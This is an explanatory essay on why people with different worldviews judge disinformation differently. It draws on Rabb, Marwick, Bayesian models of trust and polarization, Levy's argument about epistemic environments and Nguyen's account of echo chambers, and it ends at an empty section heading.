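# Subjective epistemologies: why one worldview finds a claim obviously false and another finds it believable

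## What it means to say that belief depends on a worldview

A subjective epistemology is the mix of beliefs, values, trusted sources and rules of reasoning that a person uses to judge whether a claim is true. The idea comes from the study of disinformation, where researchers want to know why some people believe claims that others dismiss on sight. Take the claim "the health agency is concealing deaths caused by a vaccine". Ana trusts the agency, has followed its advice for years, and knows a nurse who reports side effects to it. She finds the claim absurd. Ben, who thinks the agency serves the companies it ought to regulate and remembers times when officials misled the public, finds it likely. Neither of them has seen a death record. Suppose the agency has in fact published every death it knows of. Ben is then wrong, but it is still unclear whether he reasoned badly and what part his outlook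 played.

In *What is the disinformation problem?*, Nicholas Rabb (2023) argued that nobody can explain beliefs like Ben's without understanding the worldview in which they make sense. Stated this way, the thesis is hard to dispute, but it can mean at least five different things, and some of them would overturn the ordinary notions of evidence and truth.

### Worldviews, epistemic systems, truth and justification

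A worldview is the connected set of beliefs, values and trust in sources that a person brings to a new claim. An epistemic system is narrower. It is the set of rules a person or group uses to decide what counts as a good reason to believe something. In *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2007) calls it "a framework of epistemic principles". Two people can share an epistemic system and still differ in worldview. Ana and Ben may both accept the rule that one should believe sources with a good record and doubt sources with a bad one, and disagree only about the agency's record. If Ben instead believed that dreams were better evidence than death certificates, he and Ana would disagree about the rules themselves. Rabb tends to mention worldviews and systems of reasoning together, as though they varied together, and this causes some of the problems with his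 position.

Disinformation is content that someone spreads on purpose, knowing it is false or misleading. Misinformation is also false or misleading, but the person spreading it does not intend to mislead. If a politician invented the story of the hidden deaths to win votes, it began as disinformation, but when Ben sincerely passes it on to his sister, he is spreading misinformation. Content can be misleading even if it is literally true. Rabb borrows an example from Jason Stanley, a philosopher who writes on propaganda. The sentence "Muslims are among us" is true, but saying it in certain settings encourages the audience to be afraid.

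Whether a belief is true is also a separate question from whether it is justified. The claim about the vaccine is true if the agency is concealing deaths and false otherwise, whatever Ana and Ben think. A belief is justified when good enough reasons support it, but good reasons can support a false belief. If the agency had hidden the deaths skillfully, Ana's confidence in it would have been mistaken but might still have been justified. A person who rejects the claim only because the agency has an attractive building holds a true belief for no good reason.

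### Rabb's case against the prevailing account

Rabb criticizes what he calls a paradigm, a term he takes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means a shared and often unspoken picture of a problem that shapes which questions researchers ask. He assembles this picture from American academic writing, journalism, and corporate and government statements, and sorts it into four layers. At the level of content, people assume that fact-checkers or software can separate true messages from false ones. At the level of individuals, they assume that those who believe the false ones are lazy or irrational thinkers. At the level of groups, they assume that people form online communities in which they hear only those who agree with them. At the level of institutions, they blame social media companies, fringe personalities and hostile foreign states, chiefly Russia.

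Rabb objects to each. No one has time to verify everything they believe, so even careful people rely on scientists and journalists, and they trust these sources before they begin to sort true from false. He doesn't think laziness describes the followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and cites work by Alice Marwick and a co-author which found that they question what they hear and do a good deal of research, though they arrive at harmful conclusions. Other studies he cites found that most people do encounter arguments from the other side. On foreign interference, he relies on an analysis of the 2016 US election by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who judged the effect of Russian bots marginal compared with that of mainstream American media. He adds that focusing on foreigners draws attention away from domestic deceivers, including tobacco and fossil fuel companies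 and the US government in the run-up to the Iraq war.

The division into separate realities predates social media. Kuo and Marwick (2021), in *Critical disinformation studies*, point out that the white American press long portrayed Black people as dangerous criminals, while the Black press covered what white papers ignored. Readers of the two got different accounts of the same country.

Rabb's portrait of the prevailing account seems to fit the newspapers and cable channels he quotes, some of which called believers "dumb", better than it fits researchers. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* reports answers from 150 academic specialists, given at about the time Rabb was writing. Partisanship was the explanation they most often accepted for why people believe misinformation, with 93% agreeing, and fewer than half blamed a lack of education. Most (65%) also thought that people meet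 more opposing views online than offline. These opinions are close to Rabb's own. But 79% agreed that social media had made the problem worse, and majorities also blamed lack of reflection and inattention.

Rabb instead proposes what he calls a sociopolitical account. On this account, people who believe disinformation are reasoning within worldviews that are themselves flawed or manipulated, and governments, parties, companies and media organisations have done much to shape those worldviews. A false message persuades when it fits what a person already believes or comes from someone the person trusts. It may also meet a need. Rabb suggests that denying climate change can relieve anxiety about death, and that people hold on to some beliefs to keep their standing in a group.

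Rabb names three dimensions researchers might use to describe a worldview: a person's other political stances, the underlying ideology that most appeals to them, and the figures and organisations they trust most. Ben, for example, might oppose compulsory vaccination, believe that large institutions generally protect the powerful, and trust a doctor with a popular podcast. These dimensions can conflict, since someone with Ben's politics might trust the agency because their sister works there. Rabb thinks researchers should be able to measure all three, and he would also include people's leanings towards racism, sexism, class prejudice and xenophobia, but he does not develop an instrument to measure any of them.

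Rabb's article proposes a research programme. He reviews US material, presents no new data, and leaves other countries to future work. He expects that people with market-minded worldviews would more readily believe stories in favour of carbon taxes, but he does not test whether his three dimensions predict who believes what, or whether three are enough.

### What Rabb takes from Marwick

Rabb draws largely on Alice Marwick's *Why Do People Share Fake News?* (2018) for the idea that audiences interpret what they hear, each from a social position. Marwick argues against the "magic bullet" theory of the media, which holds that a message affects every listener in the same way, as its maker intended. Scholars abandoned this theory long ago, but she still finds it in the hope that a fact-check will simply replace a false belief with a true one. Her alternative draws on "active audience" research,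 which studies what people do with a film, a novel or a news story. She considers together the people who interpret a message, the patterns in the messages, and the features of the medium that carries them. In her view, audiences make meaning, but only within limits.

Marwick relies on fieldwork by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi among American conservatives. Tripodi's subjects read speeches and draft laws closely, as they had learned to do in Bible study, and then compared their interpretation with mainstream coverage. Where the two differed, they concluded that the coverage was fake. Better reading skills might not have helped them, because they already distrusted the coverage.

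Marwick also borrows the term "deep story" from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who uses it for a narrative that expresses how life feels to a group of people. Hochschild's conservative informants in Louisiana felt that they had been waiting patiently in line for the American Dream while others cut in ahead of them. People need little further evidence to believe a news item that fits their deep story. If Ben already feels that officials despise ordinary people and keep things from them, he will find the claim about hidden deaths easy to believe.

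To test whether false news follows these patterns, Marwick classified BuzzFeed's list of the 100 top fake stories on Facebook from 2016 and 2017, along with 50 claims then popular on Snopes, a fact-checking site. She had expected most of them to lean right, but only 21 of the BuzzFeed stories did, while 11 leaned left and 41 had no political leaning. The right-leaning ones did match the deep stories. However, Marwick both drew up the themes and judged the match, with no second coder, and she calls the work a quick exercise and a starting point.

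Marwick asks why people share false stories, and Rabb extends the model to why people believe them. But people can share a story without believing it. Marwick tells of a friend's mother who, after many corrections from her daughter, shouted that she did not care whether the stories were false; she hated Hillary Clinton and wanted everyone to know it. This is good evidence about the purpose of sharing, but it is no evidence that the mother's worldview had made the stories credible to her. Rabb also credits Marwick with the notion of "subjective epistemologies", but the phrase is his. The closest she comes is to say that conservatives and liberals exist in "different epistemological realities".

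### Five readings of "depends on"

When someone says that Ben's belief depends on his worldview, the speaker may mean any of the following.

1. Causal: Ben's worldview helps to bring about his belief.
2. Reasonable: given the evidence Ben has and the sources he trusts, his belief is a reasonable one.
3. Permissive: the same evidence can leave more than one attitude reasonable, so Ana and Ben could share all their evidence and still differ without either being at fault.
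4. Relative justification: evidence supports Ben's belief, or fails to, only relative to an epistemic system, and no system is more correct than all the others.
5. Relative truth: the claim is true for Ben and false for Ana, and there is no further question of which of them is right.

The causal reading is the weakest because it passes no judgement on the belief. Ben may have inferred the concealment carefully from things he had good reason to think, or he may believe it because he would enjoy seeing the agency disgraced. His worldview is at work in both cases, but only in the first is there anything to say for his reasoning. Rabb's examples of beliefs that soothe anxiety or protect a friendship are causal in just this sense, and they sit awkwardly beside his statement that the disinformed are rational. Each of the other four readings adds something to the causal story, about how good Ben's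 reasons are, or how much the evidence settles, or what truth and justification consist in. (Strictly, a philosopher could hold any of the last three without a view on what causes Ben's beliefs. As accounts of how his belief depends on his worldview, though, they take the causal influence for granted.)

Even if Ben's belief is reasonable given his evidence and trust, justification need not be relative. Two doctors who receive different test results for the same patient may reasonably reach different diagnoses using the same textbook. Likewise, Ana and Ben can both follow the rule of believing the sources with the better record, but have different information about which sources those are. The judgment that Ben's belief is reasonable is also conditional on his trust, and leaves open whether he should have trusted the podcast doctor.

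The permissive reading goes further, because it allows beliefs to differ even when the evidence is the same. Two jurors might hear identical testimony, leaving one fairly sure that the accused is guilty and the other undecided. A permissivist may say that both are reasonable. But the permissivist can still condemn a third juror who votes to convict because of the accused man's accent, using a standard that binds all three. A relativist about justification denies that any such standard applies independently of the systems people happen to hold. The permissive reading does not lead to the relativist one, because people can reasonably reach different conclusions under common rules.

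It is harder still to show that truth depends on a worldview. The agency either is concealing deaths or is not, so if Ana and Ben are both reasonable, one reasonable person is mistaken. Someone who thinks justification is relative to a system can still think there is a single truth that systems get right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, diversity of belief does not by itself lead to relativism, though many people have found relativism a natural response to it. The same entry quotes a difficulty raised by the philosopher Harvey Siegel. "True for Ben" is easiest to understand as "Ben believes it", and if it means no more than that, the boldest of the five readings only reports his opinion. Whether relativists can give the phrase more content is part of the formal dispute over their view.

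### Where Rabb stands

Rabb uses more than one of these readings. Most of his argument needs only the causal and reasonable ones. He denies that all worldviews are "equally valid", accepts that some things are more true than others, and calls the conclusions of QAnon followers incorrect. When he calls Ben's worldview flawed, he judges it by a standard other than Ben's own. A relativist could reply that it is flawed by Rabb's standard, but then Rabb's worldview is flawed by Ben's, and calling either one flawed gives no reason to prefer the other.

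Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that different worldviews "determine what is rational or irrational", which sounds like relative justification. Near the end he urges researchers to keep searching for the most factual information available, but then asks them to treat it as "relative, not absolute truth". His denial of equal validity is not enough to show that he isn't a relativist. The American philosopher Richard Rorty also rejected the label of relativist because he did not think all beliefs equally true or good, but critics such as Boghossian and Hilary Putnam continued to call him one.

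The remark can also be read more mildly. In an earlier passage, Rabb explains that what scientists call true is what the evidence best supports at the time, and that later research may correct it. Philosophers call this fallibilism, and opponents of relativism accept it too. For example, the agency may find missed records next year and raise its count of deaths, but the number of people who died will not have changed. Rabb's discussion of science supports nothing stronger than fallibilism, so "provisional" would have been a better word than "relative".

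Rabb has his own reason to prefer the milder version. Disinformation is false or misleading content. If truth were relative to a worldview, the story of the hidden deaths would not be false for Ben, so it would not be disinformation for him, and Rabb would have no false belief to explain.

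## How trust decides which way the same evidence points

Rabb observed that a message persuades people when it comes from someone they trust. The observation leaves open how much difference trust makes, and whether people ignore a message from a source they distrust or become more inclined to believe the opposite. Probability theory offers a way to work out both. It also makes precise the idea that Ben's belief might be reasonable given the sources he trusts, since one can calculate what someone who reasoned without error would conclude from the same starting point.

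### Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 1 is certain that a claim is true, and someone with a credence of 0.5 thinks it is as likely to be true as false. The same belief can be written as odds, which are the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.60 gives odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the credence again, in this case 1.5/2.5, or 0.60.

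When new evidence arrives, what matters is how probable it would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose you think it as likely as not that it rained last night, and you find the pavement wet. If pavements are wet on 90% of mornings after rain and 10% of other mornings, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and your credence rises to 0.90. A ratio below 1 would have lowered your credence, and a ratio of 1 would have left it unchanged. Many psychologists and economists treat this rule as the standard of good reasoning, and call someone who follows it a Bayesian. The rule governs only how credence changes. It doesn't limit where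 a person starts, and philosophers dispute whether anything else does.

### The agency's denial

Suppose the health agency denies that it is concealing deaths. Ana found the claim of concealment absurd from the beginning, but to isolate the effect of trust, let her and Ben both start with a credence of 0.60 in it. Both think the agency reports either the truth or the opposite of the truth. The probability that it reports the truth, t, is 0.9 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben.

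If the claim is true, the agency would deny it only if it reports the opposite of the truth, which has probability 1−t. If the claim is false, the agency would deny it only if it is truthful, which has probability t. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1−t)/t. For Ana this is about 0.11, so her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.17 and her credence to 0.14. For Ben it is about 2.33, so his odds rise to 3.5 and his credence to 0.78. Ana and Ben now disagree sharply, even though they started with the same credence, heard the same denial and made no arithmetic mistakes.

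The denial also changes their trust in the agency. Both had thought the claim more likely true than false, so the denial counts somewhat against the agency, and Ana's trust slips to 0.86 while Ben's drops to 0.22. They carry these new levels into the next story. If the agency denies a second, unrelated claim that both again believe to degree 0.60, Ana's belief in it falls only to 0.20 this time, while Ben's rises to 0.84.

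We can instead assume that an untrustworthy agency denies the claim whether or not it is true, rather than reporting the opposite of the truth. If the claim is true, the probability of a denial is still 1−t. If the claim is false, both kinds of agency would deny it, so the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio becomes 1−t, so the denial lowers Ben's credence.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the claim before the denial | 0.60 | 0.60 |
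| Trust in the agency before the denial | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Credence afterwards, if an untrustworthy agency reports the opposite of the truth | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Trust afterwards, on the same assumption | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Credence afterwards, if an untrustworthy agency always denies | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Trust afterwards, on the same assumption | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Plain distrust, then, only weakens a correction. However little Ben trusts an agency that always denies, the ratio 1−t never rises above 1, so the worst a denial can do is nothing. For the correction to push him the wrong way, he has to think that the agency tends to say the opposite of what is true, or more exactly that it is likelier to deny the story if the story is true. (He need not imagine an agency that lies about everything. He may think it ignores baseless rumours and bothers to deny only the ones with something in them.)

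Reversal also requires the listener to think the source is competent. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* uses a Bayesian model of source credibility with two parts: expertise, the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness, the intention to give it. An agency that bungles its statistics produces noise, which supports neither side. Ben can treat the agency's denial as evidence for the claim only if he thinks the agency knows the truth.

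Both versions of the example assume that the agency's honesty is unrelated to whether this particular claim is true. That assumption is artificial for a claim about concealment, because an agency would deny hiding deaths whether or not it was hiding them. If Ana and Ben both realize this, the ratio is 1 and both stay at 0.60. Even Ana would then need evidence from someone else, such as the nurse she knows, to change her estimate.

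### When two Bayesians can move apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people with opposing views can both rationally grow more confident after seeing the same evidence, a pattern psychologists had long taken as a sign of irrationality. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

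To find out when this can happen in general, they used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each factor to whatever depends on it. The two people had to agree on the whole diagram and on how strongly each factor influences the next. They could differ only in their starting credences about the factors with no arrows leading into them. If every path from those factors to the evidence runs through the disputed hypothesis, the two people can never move in opposite directions, however far apart they begin. They can if some path bypasses the hypothesis. Ana and Ben could move in opposite directions because the path from the agency's honesty to its announcement doesn't run through the facts about the deaths.

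Such cases are not extremely rare. Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the diagrams that allow divergence and ran 20,000 trials for each simulation. The simulated pairs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

Jern and colleagues reconsidered a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side became more confident in its view. Suppose that people on each side think the experts mostly disagree with them, and that when the experts are wrong, bias makes their studies no more informative than coin tosses. Two conflicting studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong, because sound studies would probably have agreed. Since each side thinks the experts mostly hold the opposing view, each becomes more confident in its own. With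 the probabilities in the reconstruction, a supporter's estimate of the probability that the penalty deters crime rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, and an opponent's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results cannot rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it.

Their own experiment gave them more control over what people believed at the start. They showed 417 participants a chart of how common four made-up diseases were, asked which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then presented two conflicting test results. Depending on which diseases the tests indicated, a Bayesian should have become more or less confident. The experimenters told some participants that the tests could not both be right. Among those who should have become more confident, 43% did, compared with 22% of a comparison group whose confidence the tests should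 not have changed. Among participants who should have become more confident but were not given that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. The starting beliefs pushed people in the predicted direction, but many individuals responded differently.

### Climate scientists and election officials

People have no reason to distrust the source of the evidence in an abstract medical puzzle. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) applied the same kind of network to climate change, a subject on which people do distrust the source. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They measured worldview by support for unregulated markets.

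The message raised estimates of agreement among scientists everywhere, from an average of 57% without it to 91% with it. In Australia, people who read it were also more likely to accept that humans are causing warming, and the gain was largest among supporters of free markets. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets who read it accepted human-caused warming less and trusted climate scientists less than similar people who had not read it.

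This is thin evidence for a reversal. The study compared different groups of people, since nobody answered both before and after reading the message. The message had a tiny effect on acceptance of warming compared with worldview. The difference between the countries in how worldview changed the message's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* later found no such backfire among right-leaning people or those with little trust in climate scientists.

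Cook and Lewandowsky's explanation is still useful because it relies on the distinction between the two kinds of untrustworthy agency. They estimated the probabilities in their network from the survey answers. Among people who reject human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists, the estimated chance of a scientific consensus was 0.84 for Americans and 0.48 for Australians. They take the American figure to mean that such people expect scientists to manufacture a consensus, perhaps by collusion or groupthink.

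But scientists who would announce a consensus whatever the truth are like the agency that always denies, so their announcement should leave a distrustful person's belief roughly unchanged. It should lower his belief in human-caused warming only if he thinks a consensus is less likely when that warming is real than when it isn't. In the fitted American network, a person who distrusts scientists thinks it much less likely, giving a consensus a probability below 0.05 if humans are causing warming. The reversal depends on that number, but the survey probably provides little evidence about it, because few people both accept human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

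Distrust can also supply a rival explanation. Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023), in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, surveyed 1,642 Americans while officials were still counting the votes, and asked what they would believe about fraud if either candidate won. Belief in fraud rose when the person's preferred candidate lost and fell when he won, and both shifts were larger in stronger partisans. According to Olson (2023), in *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*, a Dartmouth College news report on the study, about a third of the sample attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud.

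Voters can reason soundly from what they already believe and conclude that fraud caused their candidate's loss, though wishful thinking may also play a part. A voter might be 90% sure that most people voted for her candidate, and think there is a 20% chance that fraud would reverse such a win. Officials then announce that he lost. She had given a probability of 0.10 to a real loss and 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.18, to a stolen win, so she should now give theft a probability of 0.18 / 0.28, or 0.64. A voter with the same view of fraud who had expected a close race, and given the candidate an even chance, would put it at only 0.17. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2022), presenting an earlier version of their work, similarly concluded that rational inference from biased starting beliefs may account for the apparent bias in how people updated.

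On this account, showing the first voter the official count again does little good, because she already has an explanation for it. Wager said in the Dartmouth report that one has to address "the auxiliary beliefs that are supporting that short circuit".

### Where the distrust comes from

All these models begin with people who already trust or distrust a source. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) ask how that trust or distrust develops. In their model, a person hears reports on one issue after another and never learns the right answers. She can check a source only against her own reasoning from logic or personal experience. She knows this reasoning is weak but wrongly believes it is free of political bias.

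She comes to trust the sources that tend to agree with her. In the simplest version of the model, her trust in a source eventually settles at

trust = source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) ÷ accuracy of her reasoning

Accuracy here is the correlation of a source's reports, or a person's own conclusions, with the truth. Bias is their correlation with the conservative position on each issue after the effect of the truth is removed, so a liberal slant is negative. Suppose a conservative's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.20 and a bias of 0.16. Her trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.80 is 0.80. Her trust in a conservative outlet with an accuracy of 0.30 and a bias of 0.70 is 0.30 + (0.16 × 0.70)/0.20, or 0.86, so she trusts the much less accurate source more. A liberal with the same accuracy and the opposite bias has a trust of −0.26 in that outlet. Because this is negative,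 the liberal treats the outlet's reports as evidence for the opposite, even though they have a weak positive correlation with the truth. In this way, a person who has never caught a source lying could still form the belief that makes corrections backfire.

Gentzkow and colleagues describe this as small biases producing large divisions between people. A bias of 0.16 is small on a scale that runs to 1, but it is nearly as large as the conservative's accuracy of 0.20, and the formula divides by accuracy. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.80, her trust in the slanted outlet would be only 0.44. The effect should therefore be strongest on subjects such as vaccine safety or global temperature, where most people can find out very little for themselves.

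The disagreement also depends on slanted outlets. If every source is neutral, the conservative and the liberal in the basic model both settle on the most accurate one and agree. With strongly slanted sources, requiring people to hear from all sides may not help, since each person still judges the sources by her own reasoning. In some versions of the model, it makes the disagreement worse. Gentzkow and colleagues derived these results in theory and did not test them on people. *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation* comes a little closer to such a test, using a simulated online search in three countries. Attitudes moved apart in the United States, while beliefs developed differently in the other two, so a mechanism that seems general in theory may depend a good deal on where people live.

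In this model each source has a true accuracy, so a person's trust can be too high or too low. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *Fake News!*. They point out that if rational people can diverge symmetrically, each may call the other's material misinformation, and the label then expresses little more than the speaker's own background beliefs. They accept that in other cases the evidence settles the matter. Ana and Ben's arithmetic is symmetrical, but the agency either has a good record or it doesn't, and the one whose t better matches that record can better judge how much weight to give a denial.

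### Whether such a model could ever be wrong

A modeller who is free to choose people's priors, or starting credences, can make almost any response look rational. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* comes close to doing this. It describes Americans as "acting rationally", with "strongly skewed priors", when they kept believing that the 2020 election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. They may have been, but the same could be said of anyone who never changes their mind. A milder form of this objection applies to the climate study, because Cook and Lewandowsky estimated eight probabilities from the same answers they wanted to explain.

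The best reply is to measure people's starting beliefs before the evidence arrives and then see whether those beliefs predict the response. *Suspicious Minds* does this with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked people before the 2020 election how accurately they thought officials would count the votes. After the election, voters on the losing side who had not expected to lose lowered their rating by about half a point more than those who had. The arithmetic of the stolen election predicts this difference, although disappointment might also explain it. But ratings also fell, by smaller amounts, among Biden supporters who had not expected him to win. They had no reason to wish for a fraudulent election, so surprise itself seems to have reduced their trust in the count.

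A researcher could do the same for Ben by asking him, before the agency speaks, how likely it would be to deny the story if the deaths were real, and how likely if they were not. The likelihood ratio from his two answers predicts the direction and size of the change in his credence. If his credence then moves the other way, the model has failed for him.

Some ways of responding to evidence are also irrational whatever a person's starting beliefs. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Ben could make a similar mistake. If he thinks the agency reports the opposite of the truth with probability 0.7, his credence rises to 0.78 when it denies the deaths, but it must fall to 0.39 if the agency admits them. Few real people in his position would be likely to respond to an admission that way.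 If both a denial and an admission would raise his credence, he isn't following Bayes' rule, whatever he believes about the agency. If he instead thinks the agency denies everything it can, an admission would rightly make him certain, but a denial must then lower his credence to 0.51.

A Bayesian's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. *Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, argues that this limits what the Bayesian approach can explain, because people can often foresee which way their opinions will go. Someone who moves to a very liberal city, or starts listening every day to Ben's podcast doctor, may have a fair idea of what they will think in a year. On the standard Bayesian account, if Ben rationally expects the podcast to leave him more convinced that the agency is hiding deaths,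 he ought to be more convinced already. Differences in trust do not remove this problem. Dorst still thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but to defend that view he has to give up the standard account and allow for people who are unsure what the rational response to their evidence would be.

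## The view that believers reason soundly from the sources they trust

One can use Bayes' rule to work out what Ben should conclude from the agency's denial if he distrusts the agency, but not whether he should have distrusted it. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University, argues that distrust like Ben's is often reasonable too. He set out to write a book blaming false beliefs on failures of reasoning, but changed his mind during the Covid lockdowns. He now thinks that people who reject climate science or vaccines mostly respond to evidence in the same way as people who accept them. He compares those who reject them to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

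### Levy's argument

Levy (2023), in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, starts from how little anyone can check for themselves. Most people who accept that a virus causes Covid have little idea what a virus is. Scientists are in much the same position, since even within their own field they rely on instruments, data and theories that other people produced. Levy therefore holds that most knowledge of complex matters can come only through testimony, which in philosophy covers anything a person learns from what others say. He doesn't regard testimony as second best, because someone who knows only which experts to ask may keep up with changes in expert opinion better than someone who relies on the little science they have picked up.

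Informants can be mistaken or dishonest, so people filter what they hear. They look for signs of competence, such as qualifications, a record of being right and agreement with other informants. They also look for signs of goodwill, such as shared values, because someone with opposed values may want to exploit them. Psychologists have found both habits in children, and Levy thinks both are sensible.

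Philosophers call such signs higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is or how well someone has judged it. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither has found a mistake, but each now has a reason to be less sure. Levy thinks that psychologists often mistake this kind of reasoning for bias. In one experiment he discusses, 54% of lung specialists who read a patient's case ordered a CT scan. When the experimenters said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the symptoms were the same. Levy replies that when specialists divide almost evenly, a colleague's decision is a reason to go ahead with the scan.

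The same signs lead different people to trust different sources. Levy's main example is American conservatives and climate science. Academics in the United States lean left, and Levy suggests that Republican mistrust pushes them further left by keeping conservatives out of universities and antagonising those who work there. In a survey he cites, 58% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said that colleges have a negative effect on the country, compared with 19% on the Democratic side. A conservative who looks for goodwill will therefore trust climate scientists less, and Republican politicians and the apparent experts on Fox News more. His neighbours don't seem worried about the climate either. Like most of the liberals who accept the science, he can't assess it for himself.

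The history of American opinion on climate change gives this account some support. Millar, who is otherwise a critic of Levy's, writes in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* (2023) that American conservatives and liberals were almost equally likely to accept the scientific consensus until the issue became political in the 1990s. After that, politicians and commentators on the two sides began giving them very different messages. If conservative values alone made the science hard to believe, the two groups should have diverged sooner.

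Some signs of competence are forged, which Levy calls epistemic pollution. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change" and copied the format and sections of the real intergovernmental panel's reports. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Such forgeries lead people to trust bad sources and, once discovered, to trust good sources less. Experts are fooled too. The historian Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote a well-known book about such campaigns, admits in it that she once taught students "both sides" of a debate about acid rain, using arguments that scientists had refuted years before. According to Levy, a rational person who encounters enough pollution will end up with false beliefs.

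Levy holds that there are reliable authorities, so he is not a relativist. By a "bad belief" he means one that conflicts with the view of the relevant authorities, when the public could easily find out either the evidence or what the authorities think. He thinks a scientific consensus becomes reliable when all the relevant disciplines have tested it over a long period. Climate science meets this standard. Early in the pandemic, he thought there was not yet such a consensus on how governments should respond, and he said he did not know whether strict lockdowns were right. On his view, Ben's belief in hidden deaths may be reasonable given the information Ben has, but it is unjustified given all the available evidence.

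### Bubbles and echo chambers

People can also miss good sources because they never hear from them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes this from distrusting those sources, though journalists and social scientists often treat the two as the same problem. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from relevant outsiders. If all your friends are professors of aesthetics and you get your news from them, you may hear about every new opera but not that your country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and where membership requires sharing certain core beliefs, including beliefs that support this difference in trust.

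In a 2002 essay on extremism, the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote of a "crippled epistemology", which is close to a bubble. He argued that fanatics may reason sensibly from the few things they know, most of which they learned from each other. Supplying the missing information can burst a bubble, but people in an echo chamber have already seen that information and dismissed it. Nguyen points out that, for the same reason, studies showing that most people see news from both sides are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

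Insiders can even treat criticism as confirmation. The philosopher Endre Begby calls one way of doing this evidential pre-emption. Suppose Ben's podcast doctor warns his listeners that the agency will deny the story and the newspapers will call them cranks. When both happen, Ben has already discounted them. Begby argues that this can be rational, because the doctor's warning was evidence too. Nguyen adds that the doctor's prediction has come true, which gives Ben some reason to trust him more. His real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. One believer, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where he had read the theory decided that he was a paid actor and became more certain of the conspiracy.

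Ben had better reason to discount the denial than to trust the doctor more afterwards. An agency would deny such a story whether or not it was true, so correctly predicting the denial is almost no evidence that the doctor is honest. Correctly predicting something surprising, such as the month in which the agency would withdraw the vaccine, would be stronger evidence.

The hardest case for anyone who wants to blame believers is Nguyen's example of a child whose family and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. A child can hardly be at fault for trusting them. As a teenager she seeks out new sources, checks the credentials of unfamiliar experts, and becomes more confident in a theory when its predictions succeed. But she judges every new source by beliefs she absorbed at home, so the more she investigates, the less she trusts outsiders.

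Nguyen calls the reasoning of people in echo chambers "surprisingly close to rational", but he faults the teenager's for depending on the order in which she met her sources. What a person should believe depends on her total evidence, whatever order it came in. If the teenager had met the outside sources first, she would probably have found the echo chamber's claims suspicious. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same credence from the same evidence in any order. The teenager instead uses her judgment of each source to vet the next and never reconsiders her first judgments.

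To correct this, she would have to suspend all her beliefs and start again, giving every source the same tentative trust. Nguyen concedes that she may be psychologically unable to do this, and that nothing she knows gives her a reason to try. But Derek Black, who grew up as a future leader of the American white nationalist movement, did start again. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding a view of the world.

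### Could believers have checked?

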